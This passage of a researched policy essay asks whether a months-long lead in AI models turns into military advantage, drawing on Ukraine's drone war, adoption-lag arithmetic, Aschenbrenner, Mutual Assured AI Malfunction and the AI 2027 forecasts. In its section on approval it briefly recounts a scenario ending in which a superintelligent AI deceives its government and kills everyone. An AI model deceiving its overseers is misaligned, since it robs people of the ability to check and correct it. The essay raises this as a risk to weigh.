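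Ukraine shot down 82% of that total. In early December, its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said it was shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If that rate also held in November, Ukraine shot down about 84% of the slower drones, so jet engines gave Russia only a small advantage by then. But about 560 jet-powered drones would still have got through, and Drapatyi called the remaining 20% a "bloody awful situation".

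Russia has kept up without a strong electronics industry. Ukrainian military intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in Russia's new Geran-5 drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. Weak civilian industry has therefore delayed Russia less than its experience with electricity might suggest, but it leaves Russia vulnerable if suppliers cut it off, as suppliers of electrical equipment did in the First World War.

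### Battlefield data

By 2024, Ukraine had collected about 2 million hours (228 years) of drone video, according to Forces News. It uses the footage to train models to recognise targets. David Hambling, who writes about drones, thinks this gives Ukraine a clear advantage because Russia lacks comparable cloud storage. Russia has as many chances to film the war, so the difference is in keeping the footage and organising it for training.

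Ukraine has offered to share its combat data with allies such as Britain, which is funding an AI centre inside the Ukrainian defence ministry. robotics.press' *Deep Signal* reports that developers can also work with combat data through a system built by Palantir. Sharing lets allies benefit from a war they aren't fighting, while China has to rely on data from Russia or from its own exercises. However, a model trained to find Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may be little help in finding Chinese landing craft at sea.

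### Why war shortens the adoption lag

Designers get far more feedback in war than in peacetime. Suppose a new guidance module raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 30% to 40%. To be reasonably sure of detecting the improvement, an army would have to fly about 350 drones with the module and 350 without. Kryzhanivska reported in November that Ukraine had budgeted around €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, or about 25,000 a day. The trial would use about 3% of one day's supply. A peacetime force that flies ten tests a week would need 16 months to run the same trial, and its tests wouldn't include an enemy trying to defeat the module.

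Procurement is also looser. Brave1 has awarded more than 470 grants, averaging about 2.8 million hryvnias each, and its online market offers units 46 AI products. Since July 2025, it has run a scheme for companies to test their systems in Ukraine. Both armies have created separate organisations for drone warfare that pass lessons from the front to the people who train and equip new units. A manufacturer can therefore learn within days that its drone fails against a new jammer, instead of waiting for a formal test report.

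These shortcuts matter because designs soon become obsolete. If jamming changes every six months, an army that needs two months to field a response can use it for four. An army that needs five months can use it for one, and an army that needs a year always fields its response after the jamming has changed. Peacetime forces don't face this pressure, which helps explain why countries at war have historically adopted new weapons a few years sooner.

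This speed is hard to match with expensive equipment. Ukraine's budget averages about €3,300 per drone, so losing 50 in a trial costs roughly as much as two American Switchblades. No navy could test submarines that way. But armed forces can copy some of the methods in peacetime, such as letting units deal directly with manufacturers, and can run frequently updated software on expensive equipment that changes slowly.

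Armies also learn less from watching a war than from fighting one. In March 2026, the PLA's newspaper praised Rubikon, Russia's drone warfare centre, for linking front-line units with developers, but left out its reliance on cheap, expendable drones. ISW argues that the PLA tends to pick lessons that fit the large drones and AI swarms it was already building, though ISW accepts that the PLA's approach may turn out to be better.

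An army can also lose technology it adopted quickly. Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite network on February 1, 2026, and struggled to fly drones over long distances. In November, new speed limits on Starshield, Starlink's version for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed. Neither army could quickly replace the network, which an American company controls.

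### How much AI has changed the war

Drones have greatly changed the fighting in Ukraine, but AI explains only part of that change. ISW concluded in 2026 that neither side had widely used AI-enabled swarms and that small, simple FPV drones still dominated the battlefield. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI is very useful for particular jobs, such as recognising targets and extracting intelligence from text and sound. AI typically doesn't find, select and attack a target without human help. Some of Russia's newest designs can do all of this, according to Kryzhanivska, but that doesn't show how often Russia uses the capability.

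AI also competes with a much simpler technology, the fibre-optic cable. A drone that trails one needs no radio link, so nobody can jam it. According to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's have such cables.

A hypothetical example shows how much the value of AI guidance depends on jamming. Suppose a pilot hits the target on half of all flights when the link holds, and the software hits it on 40% of flights when the link fails:

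| Share of flights jammed | Hits without AI | Hits with AI | Hits with a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 49% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 90% | 5% | 41% | 50% |

AI makes drones eight times as effective under heavy jamming but hardly helps under light jamming. The cable does slightly better in every row, though a real cable can snag or break and limits how far the drone can fly. Because jamming varies along the front, sceptics and enthusiasts may both be right about the units they have observed. Also, ISW's first sceptical study dates from June 2025, when large-scale use of AI guidance was only beginning.

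### Whether the best models go with the fastest adoption

The United States has the best AI models but has not been the fastest to adopt AI in drone warfare. Ukraine has no frontier model developer, yet it put AI guidance on large numbers of drones within two years of demonstrating it. Over a similar period, the Pentagon's Replicator initiative delivered hundreds of drones instead of the planned thousands. A model that recognises a tank can be small enough to run on a cheap chip aboard a drone, so being a few months behind the frontier makes almost no difference to this use.

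The United States looks stronger in uses that need a frontier model. Its forces used Claude in a large air campaign, and none of the evidence on China shows a comparable use in war.

China may take about as long as the United States to deploy a new chatbot. If suppliers in early 2025 met their deadlines of three to six months, some PLA units had DeepSeek five to eight months after R1's release. This estimate allows no time for choosing a supplier. ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's portal nearly seven months after the press first reported the plan. If both militaries took equally long to adopt new models, the AI that Chinese forces use would be about seven months behind that of US forces, which is the average gap between the two countries' models. The comparison favors China because it uses a deadline for a few PLA units but a completed deployment open to 3 million Americans.

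## Forecasts of whether a short AI lead becomes a military advantage

Fielded lag, the difference in age between the AI that two armed forces actually use, depends on three quantities:

follower's fielded lag = model lag + follower's adoption lag − leader's adoption lag.

Suppose the model lag is seven months, and the leader's forces take 36 months to bring a model into routine use while the follower's take 24. The fielded lag is then 7 + 24 − 36 = −5 months, so the follower's forces use the newer AI.

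Seven months is the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. The adoption lags are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for either country, and other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Model lag | Leader's adoption lag | Follower's adoption lag | Follower's fielded lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower adopts a year sooner | 7 | 36 | 24 | −5 |
| Both adopt equally slowly | 7 | 36 | 36 | 7 |
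| Both adopt six times as fast as in the first row | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Model lag grows to 18 months | 18 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Leader adopts a year sooner | 7 | 24 | 36 | 19 |

(All figures are in months.)

The leader in models stays ahead in the field as long as its forces take less than seven months longer to adopt them than the follower's. The length of the adoption lags matters only because longer lags leave more room for large differences. Assume that both forces take equally long on average, and that each one's lag varies independently between systems, following a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 12 months, the follower fields first for about a third of systems. If it is two months, the follower fields first for fewer than 1%. The model lag therefore largely determines who fields first when both sides adopt quickly.

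### The argument that a short lead could be decisive

How much better the leader's weapons are depends on how fast weapons are improving, as well as on how many months earlier the leader fields them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies this idea to AI in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He uses the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat a large, dug-in Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost everything, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

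The arithmetic holds for a lead of two or three years. If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead is worth ten years of progress at the old rate, so two or three years are worth 20 to 30. A seven-month lead is worth only about six years, half the time between the American F-22 fighter and China's J-20. It would be worth 25 years only if the century of progress took less than two and a half years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves itself fast enough, because the leader might have superhuman AI while its rival's was still roughly human-level.

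The coalition's lead in the Gulf War was in weapons it had already built and trained with. An army whose AI has designed a better tank still has to build it. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down, but expects robots to build factories and the economy to grow by tens of percent a year. Growth at that rate would take years to produce a decisive advantage in numbers. If both economies end up growing at 30% a year but the leader's reaches that rate seven months earlier, the leader's economy becomes only 17% larger relative to the follower's than it would have been without the head start.

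The leader might also choose to give up its lead. Aschenbrenner suggests that it may need to pause for six months, when progress is fastest, to make sure it can control its AI. That would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead.

Some of Aschenbrenner's forecasts can already be checked. He expected electricity to limit the largest training clusters more than chips, and thought there was a good chance that China could make enough chips within a few years. So far, China has plenty of electricity and too few chips. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found the essay more convincing on computing and energy in general than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls went against Aschenbrenner's expectations. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips has since moved policy back towards what Aschenbrenner expected. His central claim about military advantage remains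 untested because nobody has built superintelligence.

### Whether rivals would allow it

A rival that believed this argument would have a reason to act before it lost. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country defeat others by conventional or cyber means while their nuclear weapons still deterred it from going further. A "strategic monopoly" would also overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by locating missile submarines. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to a monopoly, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

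The sabotage could escalate from spying to covert interference with training, then to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leader couldn't prevent all of this. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's recent use of drones to attack data centres. This shows that data centres can be targets, but not that a government would start a war to stop an AI project.

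Horowitz doubts that a rival's AI lead would provoke a pre-emptive strike. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that such a strike makes sense only if human-level AI is a finish line, coming second is worthless, and the attacker knows what to hit and when. A government that doubted any of these would probably try to catch up instead, especially if its rival had nuclear weapons. There are also many data centres, so destroying one might not achieve much.

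A simple inequality shows why the two sides are closer than they seem. Sabotage is worthwhile if

p × s × L > C,

where p is the chance that the rival's lead would otherwise be decisive, s is the chance that sabotage prevents this, L is the loss from being dominated and C is the expected cost of retaliation. If p and s are both 50%, L has to be more than four times C. A missile strike on a nuclear power could easily fail this test, because a nuclear war might be as bad as domination. Covert sabotage could pass it, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Horowitz accepts that AI companies probably face constant cyberattacks already, some perhaps with state backing, but doubts that these would be decisive.

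Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the superpowers already faced a threat of mutual sabotage. American companies have since built larger data centres and handed more of their research to AI, so the threat hasn't visibly deterred them. It is hard to tell whether anyone has carried it out, since training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. Horowitz objects to arguments about secret threats partly because evidence can rarely disprove them.

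The period just before a breakthrough could be the most dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers a China that expects to reach superintelligence three months after the United States. China might accept defeat, do something drastic, or threaten to do so to get a deal. Because governments act on what they fear, a short lead could cause a crisis even if it would never have produced a military advantage.

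### Scenarios with dates

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) is the most detailed of these forecasts. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI that matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence by December. By August, Chinese AI is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's AI has made the company's research on algorithms 25 times as fast, so a two-month lead equals about four years of progress without AI. Officials worry that a six-month lead in AI for cyberwarfare could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". According to the project's summary, a race to superintelligence ends in war, a deal or the weaker side's effective surrender.

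The AI Futures Project has graded its predictions twice, in AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It estimated in early 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 70–90%. Individual predictions did better or worse:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on a software engineering test reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
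| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Other leading American companies are 3–9 months behind the first | 0–2 months |
| China concentrates its AI projects and computing power in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on Epoch AI's index, which may understate the gap |

This is a good record for such specific predictions, but the group graded itself and chose how to combine the results. None of the graded predictions was about military power, so their success is weak evidence about whether small gaps in AI become large gaps between armed forces. The absence of the predicted Chinese mobilisation is more relevant to that question, because the scenario's military crisis depends on both governments treating AI as a race they must not lose.

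The scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, according to co-author Eli Lifland in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. The group never held those dates as firm expectations, and Lifland's own median for superhuman programming was 2030. Kokotajlo later moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

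### Disagreement over timing

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI will be able to do most human work, partly because they are forecasting different things. In November 2026, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Patel had just moved towards Kokotajlo's view (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The table also includes two leaders of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis. Hassabis's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly human-level AI, comes from *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). The figures from Metaculus, a forecasting site, come from *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*.

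| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

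Legg gave the 50% estimate in September, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). By late November, he had moved to a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, a much lower bar than Erdil's full automation.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips, which depends on whether the returns parameter stays above 1. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that this kind of self-improvement produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Even Erdil's estimate is high enough to justify a defence ministry planning for that outcome.

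The dates matter because weapons take so long to develop. A major American programme that starts now and takes the usual 12 years will deliver its first usable weapons in late 2038. If Erdil's median is right, armed forces have time for one full generation of weapons before full automation, and differences in how well they adopt ordinary AI could decide who is ahead. If superintelligence arrives by 2029, before any such programme can deliver, its early military effects would have to come through software or through weapons that forces already had or could build quickly.

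It may also be unclear when AGI has arrived. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the world had entered the AGI era, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed. Legg, who helped to popularise the term, told the *Financial Times* that current models didn't meet OpenAI's own definition. This supports Horowitz's objection to treating AGI as a finish line, because military planners will struggle to plan around AGI if experts can't agree on whether anyone has crossed it.

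### The case for gradual adoption

Horowitz mainly objects that a technical breakthrough is not the same as adoption by a government. In the ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz worried that American companies would lead in AI while bureaucracy and budgeting held back the US armed forces, and that China might develop the technology later but adopt it faster. This scenario is the first row of the fielded-lag table. Horowitz, who helped run Replicator as a Pentagon official, said that shifting about 0.05% of defence spending to cheap drones required more than 40 briefings to Congress.

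Horowitz suspects that armed forces underestimate how quickly AI will improve but may be right about how long it takes to design and build equipment. Britain's Royal Air Force believes an autonomous fighter won't be viable before 2040. Horowitz thinks the AI for more autonomous aircraft could be ready well before then, and factories might even be able to build the aircraft more cheaply, but budgets and procedures could still delay them until 2040.

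Reorganising around a new technology too early can also waste time. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, describes how the US Army reorganised itself in the 1950s around small battlefield nuclear weapons. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the new units were too small for long fights. The episode took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the wars it might actually face. In the early 2000s, the Army began redesigning its units around automated vehicles that never matured, and the cancelled programme cost tens of billions of dollars. Plummer would use AI now for analysis, logistics and administration, but wouldn't reorganise forces around it until it proves reliable in combat.

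If reorganising around AI now carries a 20% risk of failing and losing eight years, the expected loss is about 19 months, so moving early is worthwhile only if success would save enough time to outweigh that. But the risk falls as the technology improves, and Plummer wrote before American forces used Claude to process targets in a major air campaign. Those forces did not redesign their units, so the campaign is stronger evidence for using AI quickly than for reorganising around it.

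Clancy and Naugle's model gives another reason to expect gradual change. AI needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled people, and increasing the supply of each involves a different delay. When a country relieves one shortage, another holds it back, so growth slows even in a country with plenty of chips. The model is qualitative, so it can't show how long each delay lasts.

Sceptics and believers in rapid change may disagree less about how slowly past technologies changed society than about whether AI will be different. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, whereas many people in AI expect superintelligence to transform the world soon after it arrives. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends the gradual view but makes an exception for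 some future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

### Whether AI can shorten its own adoption

The main disagreement is therefore about whether very capable AI would remove the delays that have slowed earlier technologies. AI can already write software and draft plans, but factories, field tests, training and trust are harder to speed up, so they limit the total gain. The following example assumes that AI makes design, software and planning ten times as fast and changes nothing else:

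| Stage | Weapon, before | Weapon, with AI | Cyber tool, before | Cyber tool, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Contracts and planning | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Production | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Training and approval | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total months | 36 | 21.6 | 8 | 2.6 |

The weapon arrives 1.7 times as fast and the cyber tool about three times as fast. Even if AI made design and planning instant, the weapon would still take 20 months.

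This changes the first row of the fielded-lag table. If only the leader has such AI, its adoption lag falls from 36 months to 21.6 while the follower's stays at 24. The fielded lag goes from −5 months to 9.4, so the leader's forces move ahead. But the follower gets equally good AI seven months later. If that cuts its adoption lag by the same proportion, to 14.4 months, the fielded lag is 7 + 14.4 − 21.6 = −0.2, and the two forces are almost level. In the seven months when it alone has the better AI, the leader could finish two cyber tools, one after the other, but not one weapon.

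The leader would gain a lasting advantage in weapons only if AI also sped up the slow stages, or if the follower went much longer without comparable AI. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up production. In *AI 2027*, the United States uses superintelligence to industrialise rapidly, but some human delays remain, such as the "excruciatingly slow" pace at which new medicines pass through regulators.

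Evidence from Ukraine suggests that AI can shorten training. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that an elite drone pilot hits the target up to 70–75% of the time and an average one perhaps 15–20%. Companies building AI guidance reported hit rates above 80% after about 30 minutes of training. Their figures may be too favourable, but AI guidance could plausibly shorten training because it does the hardest part of the job and leaves the soldier less to learn. Training a headquarters to reorganise its work around AI is a different problem, because there is no single skill that software can take over.

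Production is harder to speed up. Horowitz points out that even a fully funded missile programme soon reaches the limits of its factories, which take a long time to expand. Faster planning can make a shortage of weapons worse, since an army that finds more targets needs more weapons to hit them. AI might help design simpler weapons that ordinary factories can make, which would speed up production without requiring robots.

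Officers have more reason to trust an AI model that makes fewer mistakes, but they may be unable to check the work of one that is much more capable than they are. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the government quickly deploys superintelligence throughout its armed forces, and the AI, which has been deceiving the government, kills everyone. The scenario is speculative, but it illustrates why faster approval isn't always better, and a government that took the risk seriously would deliberately keep some of the delay.

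### Cyber operations

The strongest case that a short lead matters is in cyber operations, because they need little hardware and a small team can use a better model as soon as it has access. If both nations take equally long to adopt new models, the leader gets each new ability earlier than the follower by the full length of its lead in models. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough for a military advantage, partly because superhuman hacking might disable an opponent's forces before the leader had deployed its AI widely.

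Horowitz thinks people overestimate how easy it is to disable an opponent's networks. Important military networks are well protected, and their defenders constantly face attacks. Horowitz calls Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, arguably the most successful cyberattack ever to cause physical harm, and it was very hard to achieve. More capable AI could reduce the skilled work involved, so future attacks may be easier than past ones. But the attacker would still need to know how the opponent's systems work, and couldn't safely rehearse on the real ones.

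A follower can also use AI for defence, and its model doesn't need to be as good as the attacker's if an older one can find and fix most of the same weaknesses. How quickly defenders apply the fixes then matters as much as which model they have, and a force with old, poorly maintained systems could stay exposed long after a fix exists. The leader has the same problem, so a country with the best models could be strong in attack but weak in defence. Plummer describes Pentagon networks that still depend on computers from the 1970s.

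The effects of a successful cyberattack may also be temporary. If the victim restores its networks within two weeks, the attacker has at most two weeks to use ships, aircraft or troops against a confused opponent. A lead of a few months in cyber abilities is most useful to a country whose other forces are ready to move in that time.
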